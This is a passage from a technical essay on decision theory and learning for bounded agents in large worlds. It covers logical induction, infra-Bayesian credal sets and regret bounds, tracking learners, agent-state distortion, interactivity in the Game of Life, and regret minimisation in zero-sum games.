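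The prices have to reflect any provable pattern. Suppose a program prints 0 on every input, and for each input there is a proof of this. The price of "the program prints 0 on input *n*" on day *n* must approach 1 as *n* grows, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than *n* days. A bounded reasoner can therefore have sensible beliefs about computations it can't finish.

The criterion also works for some self-referential statements, such as "today's price of this statement is below 0.5". This statement is true at a price of 0.49 and false at 0.5. Its price has to approach 0.5, and no trader can profit from the jump from true to false, because traders must change their trades gradually as the price changes.

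Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it runs more of the possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm takes far longer to run than the traders it resists, so, as with AIXItl, the guarantee is for a large reasoner against smaller ones. The theorems describe where prices end up but give no useful limit on how long they take to get there, and the criterion covers beliefs but not actions.

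### Even bits and odd bits

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a similar prediction market to learn from hypotheses that describe only part of a sequence. Suppose the even-numbered bits are always 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from another agent that is too complex to model. Kosoy's hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which every even bit is certain to be 0. The odd bits are all 1 in some of these distributions and random in others. The set is convex, which means any mixture of its members is also a member. The paper's main theorem shows that, given a countable list of such sets, the forecasts eventually agree with any set on the list that contains the true distribution.

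In the AXRP interview, Kosoy uses a similar example to explain why an ordinary prior can't express the same belief. If we average all the distributions in the set, we get a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits too.

These extra predictions don't always do harm. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that when every even bit of a sequence is 0, a normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor learns this, whatever the odd bits are. But that predictor isn't computable. A small agent that has to predict the odd bits too can still get the even ones wrong, like the agent that loses track of the coin because it has to predict the street outside.

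### Choosing for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this idea from predictions to actions. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the different members of the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The agent judges each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable member, and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

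best policy = arg max(π) min(P in C) E[reward under π and P],

where C is the credal set.

Suppose the coin is always behind the left door in even rounds, and a rival chooses where it goes in odd rounds. In even rounds, the agent opens the left door and always gets the coin. The odd rounds are a game of matching pennies, so the agent picks a door at random with equal odds and wins half of them on average. This guarantees it an average of 0.75 coins per round without any model of the rival. Kosoy says in the AXRP interview that optimal performance in games where the players' interests are exactly opposed is a trivial result for this theory, because the agent already plans as if it were playing such a game.

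*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates credal sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is red. People usually pay less for this ticket on the second urn than on the first, and the same is true of a ticket that pays $100 on black. No single probability of drawing red explains this, because the two tickets on the second urn would then be worth $100 in total, so they couldn't both be worth less than the first urn's tickets, which are worth $50 each. But if the probability of drawing red from the second urn can be anything from 40% to 60%, each of its tickets has a worst-case value of $40.

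An agent can also put a prior over several credal sets. A policy's value is then the average of its worst-case values in each set, weighted by the prior. In the two-door example, a second hypothesis might be that the rival puts the coin on the left in at least 70% of odd rounds. If this is true and the agent learns it, always opening the left door guarantees an average of 0.85 coins per round.

Updating such beliefs takes more than applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, gives an example in which an agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The two possible environments are called Copy and Reverse Heads. In Copy, the agent gets one point if it names the side that came up. In Reverse Heads, it gets one point after heads only if it says "tails", and half a point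 after tails whatever it says.

After tails, the agent should clearly say "tails". If it doesn't randomise, its expected points before the toss depend on its plan for heads:

| Plan if the coin lands heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only the points it can still win, each answer gives one point in one environment and none in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. To avoid this, it has to remember how much the coin landing tails would have contributed to its expected points, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Adding half a point for a winning answer gives the figures in the table again. This is why the full theory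 attaches an extra weight and an extra constant to each distribution in its sets.

### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

Most of the results are about bandits, the simplest repeated decision problems. In each round, the agent chooses an option, called an arm after the lever of a slot machine, and sees the outcome. In Kosoy's 2024 version, each arm has a credal set that the agent doesn't know, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the set for the chosen arm. The regret after *T* rounds is

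R = T · V − expected total reward,

where V is the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets. The agent may find that another arm would have paid more in hindsight, but this doesn't count as regret. If the environment is kinder than the worst case, regret can even be negative.

One of Kosoy's examples is a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between beach and cinema can change for any reason, including in response to the lights. The program learns the average total and plans for the worst possible split. Over T days, its total regret, measured in drivers' waiting time, grows roughly as √T, so running it for a hundred times as many days reduces the average regret per day to about a tenth.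 This guarantee requires no model of how people choose between the beach and the cinema.

Later papers extend these results. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds for a wider class of problems, including environments with finitely many visible states where actions affect what happens later. The bounds depend on how much reward a learner can lose because it can't yet tell hypotheses apart. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies predictors that may name several possible labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. For any hypothesis class, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over *N* rounds is either constant or proportional to √*N* or *N*, up to logarithmic factors.

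A small agent can only use these results if the calculations don't take too long. Kosoy and Pathak found a type of bandit for which a learner can achieve regret of about √T in polynomial time. Their learner keeps a record of which combinations of arm and average outcome seem possible. It starts with few possibilities, which makes every arm's worst case look good, and plays the arm whose worst case looks best. When the outcomes differ too much from what it considered possible, it adds to the record and chooses again. It needs only about log T of these revisions. It may never discover some of the adversary's options, but this does no harm because the adversary never uses them.

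This works if the possible outcomes form a ball and the constraints on them are linear. Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems widely believed to have none. One such change is replacing the ball with a simplex, the natural shape for the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes. They also give an example where finding the best arm is easy if the credal sets are known, but learning the credal sets is hard. Ignoring part of the environment therefore doesn't always make the remaining problem manageable.

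### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing states. They first checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its credal set contains a single distribution.

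In their next test, the chance of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, when the chance of a reward is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always chooses arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per round. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose arm 1. This is a weak comparison, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen arm 2.

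A more informative test used two arms with reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in an order that the agents had to learn. In a safe world there was nothing else to know. In a risky world, the better-paying arm was also a trap that occasionally cost 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 99% or 1%. The results for agents that always chose the arm they currently considered best were:

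| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling, in which the Bayesian agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it, barely helped when the prior was wrong, and the median regret was still 595.2.

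The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent chooses the trap. Choosing the trap once would then lose an average of 9.6 points compared with choosing the other arm, which matches the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in the mostly risky case. In a safe world, the worse arm yields 0.4 points less per round, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose it 99 times out of 100. The agent learned which arm yielded more points but avoided that arm because it might be the trap.

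On the same assumptions, a Bayesian that has learned which arm gives the higher reward will avoid that arm if it assigns more than a 4% probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in this test therefore depends on comparing it with a Bayesian that is badly wrong and very confident. Such overconfidence can happen, but a moderately cautious prior would have prevented it.

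Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take a closed box alone or take an open box as well. The open box always contains $1. A predictor reads the agent's policy beforehand and puts $10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(11 − 10α), so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every accuracy. But it was told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tests its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

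### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The trap experiment shows how a cautious agent can miss out on reward. In the test with changing probabilities, the agent would also stay with arm 2 forever if arm 1 gave a reward of 0.7 every time and arm 2 gave 0.4. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive and could lower arm 1's reward as soon as the agent switched. That is a good reason if there is such an adversary, but most things an agent can't model, such as the weather, aren't trying to deceive it.

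A better reply is that the agent can also consider narrower hypotheses, such as "arm 1's average reward is always at least 0.6". It can then try arm 1 from time to time and give up if the results are poor. The theory requires pessimism only within each hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, and becomes more cautious only when the outcomes justify it. If the hypothesis is true, planning for the worst case also guarantees the agent a minimum reward, which planning for the best case does not.

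It is less clear what should determine the credal set. Aryal and colleagues object that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on a prior that the known limits on the probabilities don't determine. But the infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends just as much on the limits themselves. If the lowest possible probability for arm 1 had been 0.45 instead of 0.3, the infra-Bayesian agent would have chosen arm 1. The designers of a laboratory test can set the limits, but an agent in the real world has to get them some other way.

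One answer is to treat a credal set as a factual claim that the true distribution is in the set. An agent can start with many such claims and learn which ones hold. This seems satisfactory for ordinary credal sets, but it is harder to say which facts would determine the extra weights and constants the theory needs for updating.

Critics also find the general guarantees weak, because low regret doesn't rule out foolish behaviour. Suppose a machine fines an agent ten coins in some rounds, whatever the agent does. The agent can also throw away one of its coins, which never helps. The agent's hypotheses only set limits on the chance of a fine in each round. One possible policy is to throw away a coin every round as long as rounds with and without a fine strictly alternate, and to stop for good when the pattern breaks.

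This policy has low regret under all of those hypotheses. If the limits keep the chance of a fine well below 100%, the pattern will almost certainly break soon. If they allow a fine in every round, the worst case is a loss of ten coins per round. An adversary that alternated the fines would take only five coins per round in fines and make the agent waste one more, so it has no reason to alternate. But in a world where the fines do alternate, the agent wastes a coin every round forever.

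Defenders can reply that nobody would build such an agent and that the usual learning algorithms don't behave like this. They are probably right, but then our confidence comes from knowing the algorithm, not from the regret bound.

Adding partial rules to the hypotheses makes the bound more useful. Suppose the fines come in exactly those rounds whose number isn't divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1, and a policy wastes a coin per round as long as this pattern continues. The agent can avoid this mistake without knowing the full rule if its hypotheses include "there are no fines in rounds divisible by 4 or 9", which leaves all other rounds open. Under this hypothesis, an adversary could impose fines in two thirds of the rounds, which would cost the agent 6.67 coins per round. If the fines followed the exact pattern, they would cost 6.08 coins per round and the policy would waste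 one more, for a total of 7.08. The policy therefore has a regret of about 0.41 coins per round, so an agent with low regret under this hypothesis can't follow that policy.

The partial rule has to be close enough to the truth for this to work. If the rule were only "there are no fines in rounds divisible by 4", the adversary could fine the agent in three quarters of the rounds. That would cost the agent 7.5 coins per round, more than the 7.08 it loses under the exact pattern, and the bound would no longer rule out the wasteful policy.

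## What can a learner with fixed, limited capacity achieve in a larger world?

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to model everything, but it still reasons from explicit hypotheses about its environment. Many reinforcement learning agents have no such hypotheses. They store a fixed number of values, such as estimates of how much reward each action brings, and change them slightly after every round.

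The reinforcement-learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose the big world hypothesis. As Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarises it, the world is for many problems several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the best policy. In their 2024 paper on the hypothesis, they conclude that a small agent should keep adapting to its present surroundings, which they call tracking, instead of converging on one final solution.

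### A learner with one number

Tracking is obviously useful if the rules of the world keep changing. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, showed that it can help even if they never change. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes an example of this kind in detail. An agent moves among twenty places, of which ten neighbouring ones are black and the other ten white. In each round it either wanders to a neighbouring place at random or looks at the colour of the place it is in. Before each look it has to predict the colour. It can store only one number, *w*, and its probability for black is

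y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

After a look, it changes *w* to

w + α(s − y),

where *s* is 1 for black and 0 for white, and the step size α sets how strongly the agent reacts.

If α shrinks over time, *w* settles at the best fixed value. Since half the places are black, this value is 0, so the agent always gives black a probability of 1/2 and has an average log-loss of 0.69.

Now let α stay at 4. Starting from *w* = 0, a look at a black place raises *w* to 2 and the probability of black to 0.88. A second black place raises the probability to 0.92. If the agent then wanders into the white region, its first look there costs it 2.56, but this one mistake lowers the probability of black to 0.23. Such mistakes are rare, because the agent usually stays in one region for a while. Koop's best results were:

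| Share of rounds spent looking | Best step size | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 |

With very large steps, Koop's tracker did worse than the fixed value. At α = 64, for example, one look at a black place takes *w* from 0 to 32, and a white place on the next look then gives a loss of about 32. When the agent seldom looked, forgetting reduced its loss further: *w* shrank towards 0 in every round, so the agent became less sure of an old observation as time passed.

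Koop reports a similar result for Go on a 5 × 5 board. One program learned from many games how much each small pattern of stones is worth on average. Another, the tracking program, started every game with no learned values and learned by simulating games from the current position. The tracking program won most of their games and spent less time learning overall. In one position, the first program plays in the centre, because a stone there is usually valuable, and misses the winning move elsewhere. Unlike a robot in a street, the tracking program had a perfect simulator, because it was given the rules of Go.

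Both comparisons put the fixed learner at a disadvantage. In the world of two colours, it can't remember the last colour it saw. Suppose the colour differs from the previous look one time in twenty. An agent that always gives a probability of 0.95 to the last colour it saw would have an average log-loss of 0.20 without ever changing its rule. The tracker's rule for updating *w* never changes either, so we can describe the tracker as always learning or as having a fixed policy and a small memory of where it is. The example is good evidence that a small agent should use its memory to track its present surroundings, but weaker evidence that it must keep revising what it knows about how the world works.

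### What an agent state leaves out

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) separate these two uses of memory. They call everything the agent carries from one round to the next its agent state. It contains a summary of the current situation (such as "the coin was last on the left"), what the agent has learned so far, and extras such as a clock. The designer chooses a fixed rule for updating the summary.

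With S possible summaries and A actions, the agent keeps a table of S × A estimates. Each estimate Q(s, a) is for the future reward after taking action *a* when the summary is *s*. In every round the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and then moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) + β/√N.

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s*′ is the new summary, and the max picks the best next action *a*′. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *N* is the number of times the agent has tried this action with this summary, so the last term is a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. As γ rises over time, the agent plans further ahead, from about 10 rounds ahead after 100,000 rounds of experience to about 100 rounds ahead after ten billion.

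Dong and colleagues test the idea on a service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per round and always takes one round, while slow service is free and has a 50% chance of finishing in each round. If the last twelve customers all waited only one round, a new customer arrives as soon as there is room. Otherwise, one arrives in only about a tenth of the rounds. The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present, so its table has four entries.

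Always choosing fast service earns 50 cents per round. With slow service, the chance that the last twelve customers all waited one round is 1 in 4,096, so customers are nearly always scarce and the station earns about 9 cents. Occasional fast service seems to waste money, because the station's reputation recovers only after twelve quick services in a row. Two simpler comparison learners never moved away from slow service. The optimistic learner did, and in simulations it eventually earned more, although it could not represent a reputation.

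How well such an agent can do depends on what its summary leaves out. Dong and colleagues measure this by the distortion, Δ. Suppose two histories leave the agent with the same summary, and it takes the same action after each. An ideal player who remembers the whole history and then takes over may expect different total rewards in the two cases. Δ is the largest such difference over all such pairs of histories and all actions.

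For example, when the coin follows the pattern left-right-right and the summary is its last location, "right" can precede either another right or a left. Opening the left door after a "right" therefore wins either one coin or nothing, so Δ is 1. The best policy with this summary finds the coin in two rounds out of three. If the summary is instead the last two locations, it determines the next one, so Δ is 0 and the agent can learn to find every coin.

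### A bound without the environment's size

Dong and colleagues compare their agent with the best long-run average reward that any policy could achieve, including policies that use the whole history. Leaving out logarithms and most constants, their bound is

regret after T rounds ≤ (√(SA) + τ) · T^(4/5) + SA · T^(1/5) + τ⁵ + 4ΔT.

τ measures how long it takes to judge the best policy that uses only the summary. If we divide by T, every term except the last goes to zero as T grows, so in the long run the agent loses at most 4Δ per round.

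The number of states in the environment doesn't appear because the agent estimates only S × A values, and it can ignore details of the world that don't affect them. Its table contains no predictions of what it will see, so unlike the Bayesian agent with a window onto a busy street, it can't lose track of the coin by trying to predict the traffic.

The environment's difficulty still affects the bound through Δ and τ. In the service station, one slow service can drive customers away until the agent has served twelve more quickly. This takes about 120 rounds, in which the station earns about $6 instead of $60. The summary doesn't show whether customers are staying away, so Δ is about 54. The bound therefore allows a loss of more than $200 per round, though no policy can earn more than 50 cents per round on average. The agent does well in this example, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

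The bound is also useful only if the averaging time τ is finite. A policy's averaging time is the smallest τ for which, after any history, its expected average reward over the next T rounds is within τ/T of its long-run average. If τ is 100, the expected average over 1,000 rounds must be within 0.1 of the long-run average. In the game where opening the left door first jams both doors, every policy earns nothing after that mistake, so a policy that normally earns something has an infinite averaging time. The theorem still covers such environments, but its bound gives no guarantee there.

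Dong and colleagues also compare the agent only with policies whose averaging time is below a chosen limit. The agent catches up with policies that have short averaging times first and with slower ones later, apart from a loss of up to 3Δ per round. This standard seems reasonable for a small agent, because no agent can be expected to match a policy that would take a million years to evaluate.

Even where Δ is 0, the guarantee is uninformative until the agent has run for a very long time. With two summaries, two actions and the actual constants, the first term alone is still about 7 per round after a trillion rounds, although the theorem assumes that rewards never exceed 1. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds tend to be very weak and offer theirs for qualitative insight. Their service-station result comes from a version of the agent with smoother, tuned settings. The version in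 the theorem also improved, but only after a very long time.

### Limits that a designer sets

Dong and colleagues choose a small agent, but their theory also allows a larger one with a better summary. Saurabh Kumar and colleagues instead make the agent's limits part of the problem by capping the information, in bits, that it can hold. For example, an agent that patrols ten rooms with one bit of memory can remember whether the light is on in only one of them. It would do best to record the light in the room it is in and discard that record when it leaves. Kumar and colleagues (2024) write in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a small agent must "ingest, retain, and eject the right information."

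A designer can also penalize computation instead of capping it. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with DQN, a standard program that learns to play Atari games. Their version chooses an action and how long to repeat it, and loses a little reward each time it makes a decision. Given the same number of decisions in training, it beat the ordinary program in 75% of 46 games, and it made 3.6 decisions per second of play instead of 12. The agent evidently learned when a new decision was worth the penalty. But an Atari game is much smaller than the network that plays it, so although the experiment shows that an agent can limit its computation, it does not test how an agent copes with a larger world.

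Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object to limits of this kind. They argue that an information cap is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases that can be solved mathematically. They also argue that an explicit limit can be arbitrary and holds back the agent's growth, when larger models have been a major source of progress in machine learning. Lewandowski, who was one of Kumar's co-authors, and his colleagues instead propose letting the agent grow without a set limit inside a world that is always larger.

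### An agent made of the world's own cells

Lewandowski and colleagues use the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which Orseau and Ring placed their embedded agent, as an example of such a world. The grid is infinite and can carry out any computation. An agent is a machine that occupies finitely many cells and runs according to the grid's rules. Its memory has finitely many states and the rest of the grid has infinitely many, so adding cells to the agent never gives it as many states as its environment.

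A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, and its state two steps later depends on the 24 cells around it. Events outside the agent can therefore affect it only through the cells at its border. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that receives its observations through these border cells is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that sees only part of its environment.

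They also propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

The future is the agent's next T observations and actions, and the past is all its earlier ones. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence, and K(future | past) is that length when the program can also read the past. An agent that always does the same thing in a constant world scores about zero because its future is simple. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every round also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

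Their main theorem ties the highest possible interactivity to the agent's capacity C:

αC − c ≤ highest interactivity ≤ C + c,

where α is a fraction between 0 and 1 and *c* is a constant. For the lower bound, the agent uses part of its capacity to store its past and the rest to search through possible futures for one with a high score. For the upper bound, Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent can't generate behaviour much more complex than itself.

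The argument for the upper bound doesn't account for observations, which are part of "behaviour" but are generated by the environment. Suppose a tiny agent only watches a machine that repeats a list of a million random coin tosses. Once it has seen the whole list, its next million observations have a complexity of about a million bits, but they follow easily from its past. The agent's interactivity is therefore about a million bits, far above its capacity. The bound makes sense only if the agent produces everything it observes, or if we count only its actions.

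A high score doesn't require adaptation either. An agent could store the list itself and play it over and over, ignoring everything it sees. It would also score about a million bits, which is roughly the most an agent of its size could produce by itself. This example counts against the link between interactivity and adaptive behaviour, which Lewandowski and colleagues describe as a speculative thesis.

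### Agents that try to surprise themselves

Nobody can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. They take two copies of the agent's predictor, freeze one and let the other keep learning:

interactivity ≈ sum of (frozen copy's error² − learning copy's error²).

If the frozen copy's squared errors over three rounds are 1, 4 and 9, and the learning copy's are 1, 1 and 1, the score is (1 + 4 + 9) − (1 + 1 + 1) = 11. The agent tries to behave in ways that its predictor doesn't yet predict but can quickly learn to.

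According to a second theorem, an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Kumar and colleagues had set these two conditions for a test environment. The second holds almost by definition, because if the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. In the corresponding argument for simple machines, "stops learning" means that the memory never changes again, so the agent can't even remember the last colour it saw.

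In the experiments, the agent has no outside world and observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. In every round, a neural network plans the next ten actions, the two copies of the predictor are run on these actions, and the agent adjusts the network to increase the score. The agent then takes one action and updates its predictor.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, with ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero and can represent far more functions. The linear networks sustained their interactivity and produced actions that moved in slowly changing waves. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider raised their interactivity slightly, and making them deeper raised it a lot.

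Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the gain from depth to faster change. The gain does not show that deeper agents could represent more, because a stack of linear layers still computes a linear function. They also warn that their training method becomes unstable in deep networks, which may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. The deepest networks had four layers, but planning over ten steps made them behave like 40-layer networks during training. So the experiments compare how well networks can keep changing under one training method, in a setting where the agent is the entire world.

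### Is this only a lower standard of success?

An agent that can't represent the best policy can't be guaranteed to match it, so any achievable guarantee must set a lower standard. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further, arguing that the field's usual foundations work against continual learning. It proposes a new measure, deviation regret.

A lower standard is still useful if poor agents fail it. Koop's comparison meets this condition, because the tracker and the fixed learner are both scored by log-loss and the tracker does much better. The bound of Dong and colleagues meets it when the distortion is small, since the agent must then come close to the best reward that any policy could earn, however complex the environment is. Interactivity does not meet it, because an agent can score highly without responding to anything or achieving any goal.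 Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that a highly interactive agent could also learn to earn rewards that require no more interactivity than it already has, but they haven't tested this.

To get a small distortion, Dong and colleagues assume that a designer has already found a summary that keeps what matters. Finding it may be most of the work. They point out that some programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero, learn their own summaries, but the theorem doesn't cover them. It therefore shows that a small agent can do well in a vast world if a designer has already chosen what it should remember.

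Other agents make a good summary much harder to find. Two histories can look alike to an agent and still leave a rival with different memories and plans. If the rival runs a copy of the agent's program and hides the coin behind the door the agent won't open, the coin's location depends on everything the agent has learned, not only on its summary of the situation. The distortion is then at least 1, and the bound does not rule out the agent losing every coin.

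## Do games need a different design from other domains?

Rivals are much harder to summarise than streets or customers, so one might propose building an intelligent agent from two parts, one that learns about passive nature and one that plays against opponents who reason. Other agents would then cause problems only for the second part, and a theory such as AIXI might still be a good account of the first.

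The proposal has some appeal, because certain games allow a kind of safety that nature doesn't.

### Safety without a model of the opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Take rock-paper-scissors with one change: a win with rock pays two coins instead of one. Suppose a player shows rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Its average winnings per round are

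against rock: ½ · 1 − ¼ · 2 = 0
against paper: ¼ · 1 − ¼ · 1 = 0
against scissors: ¼ · 2 − ½ · 1 = 0.

The player breaks even on average against a child, a supercomputer or someone who has read its program. (The higher prize for rock makes paper more common, because paper beats rock.)

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has policies like this. Each game has a value *v*. One player has a policy that wins at least *v* on average against any opponent, and the other has a policy that loses at most *v* on average. Together the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. A player can calculate its own policy from the rules alone, and linear programming does this in polynomial time if the game is given as a table of payoffs.

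This guarantee holds however complex the opponent is, because the player has no hypotheses about its opponent that could be wrong.

If we also treat nature as an opponent, the result is often absurd. Suppose a farmer can plant potatoes, which earn 100 coins in a normal year and nothing after a July frost, or turnips, which always earn 20. A rival who controlled the weather would send frost every July, so a farmer planning against that rival would always plant turnips. If July frost comes once in a century, the farmer gives up about four fifths of what potatoes would earn on average. The farmer also has no rulebook listing everything the weather can do and what each crop would then earn.

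Safe play has a drawback in games too. In matching pennies, for example, it only breaks even against an opponent whose obvious habit could be exploited.

### Learning to play by self-play

The payoff table for poker is far too large to write down, so poker programs find approximate equilibria by playing against themselves. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, is a simple way to do this. After each round, the player works out how much more each action would have earned than the one it took, and adds this to a running total for that action. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total.

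Suppose the player shows rock in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and loses a coin to paper. Paper would have been one coin better and scissors two, so the totals are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player shows paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Say it shows scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have been one coin better and paper two, so the totals for rock, paper and scissors become 1, 3 and 2. Their probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

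If two copies of a learner play each other and both have low regret, their average policies are close to an equilibrium. Let *u* be the first copy's average payoff, and suppose neither copy's regret exceeds ε per round. Then no fixed action would have earned the first copy more than u + ε against the second copy's average policy. Against that policy, some action earns at least *v*, the value of the game, so *v* is at most u + ε. Similarly, no fixed action by the second copy could have held the first copy's average policy below u − ε. The first copy's average policy therefore earns at least u − ε, and so at least v − 2ε, against any opponent.

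If both copies use Hedge, the algorithm that follows the best of several experts, its regret bound gives an ε of about 0.015 after 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The average policy then loses at most 0.03 coins per round to any opponent. After a million rounds, it loses at most 0.003 coins per round.

The guarantee covers the average policy but not necessarily the latest one. Suppose both copies always play whatever beats the other's last move. If both start with rock, they both play paper next, then scissors, then rock again. Every round is a tie and each action comes up a third of the time, so neither copy has any regret in the long run. But anyone who saw the pattern could beat either copy in every round.

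In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended regret minimisation to games with many successive decisions. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps separate regret totals for each situation a player can distinguish. Programs that built on it beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from the same year, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and games against itself. It doesn't use regret minimisation and has no comparable guarantee, but in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

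Self-play works so well because a program that knows a game's rules can simulate millions of games against itself. A robot in a street has no such simulator, and some games don't have one either. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) argues that tests of general intelligence should use games whose rules change without warning, with no earlier data and no model to consult. A player would have to learn the rules by experience. Self-play therefore requires known rules and exactly opposed interests, not just an opponent.

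### One algorithm for chance and malice

The bandit problem is a good test of the proposal because learning theorists have studied it with both a passive environment and a hostile one. The version used here has *K* arms, and losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. In a random bandit, each arm's losses come from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial bandit, an adversary can choose any losses in that range.

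The random and adversarial versions seem to need different algorithms. In the random version, the lowest achievable regret over T rounds grows like (ln T)/Δ for each inferior arm, where Δ is how much more that arm loses per round than the best one. In the adversarial version with K arms, it grows like √(KT). For two arms and Δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, these are 138 and 1,414 after a million rounds, and 276 and 1.4 million after a trillion.

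An agent that correctly assumes random losses can therefore do far better, but the assumption is dangerous if an adversary chooses the losses. UCB1, a standard algorithm for random bandits, chooses the arm that looks best after a bonus for rarely tried arms. Apart from ties, its choices are deterministic, so an adversary can make it lose every round, just as the opposite sequence defeats a deterministic predictor. With two arms, if only the chosen arm loses each round, one arm has lost in at most half of the T rounds, so the regret is at least T/2.

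One response is to give the agent two modes. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) describes an approach that Bubeck and Slivkins introduced in 2012. The agent starts by assuming that the losses are random and keeps testing this. If a test fails, it switches permanently to an adversarial mode. This simple version of the two-part design works, but it adds a logarithmic factor to the regret bound in the adversarial case and requires knowing the number of rounds in advance.

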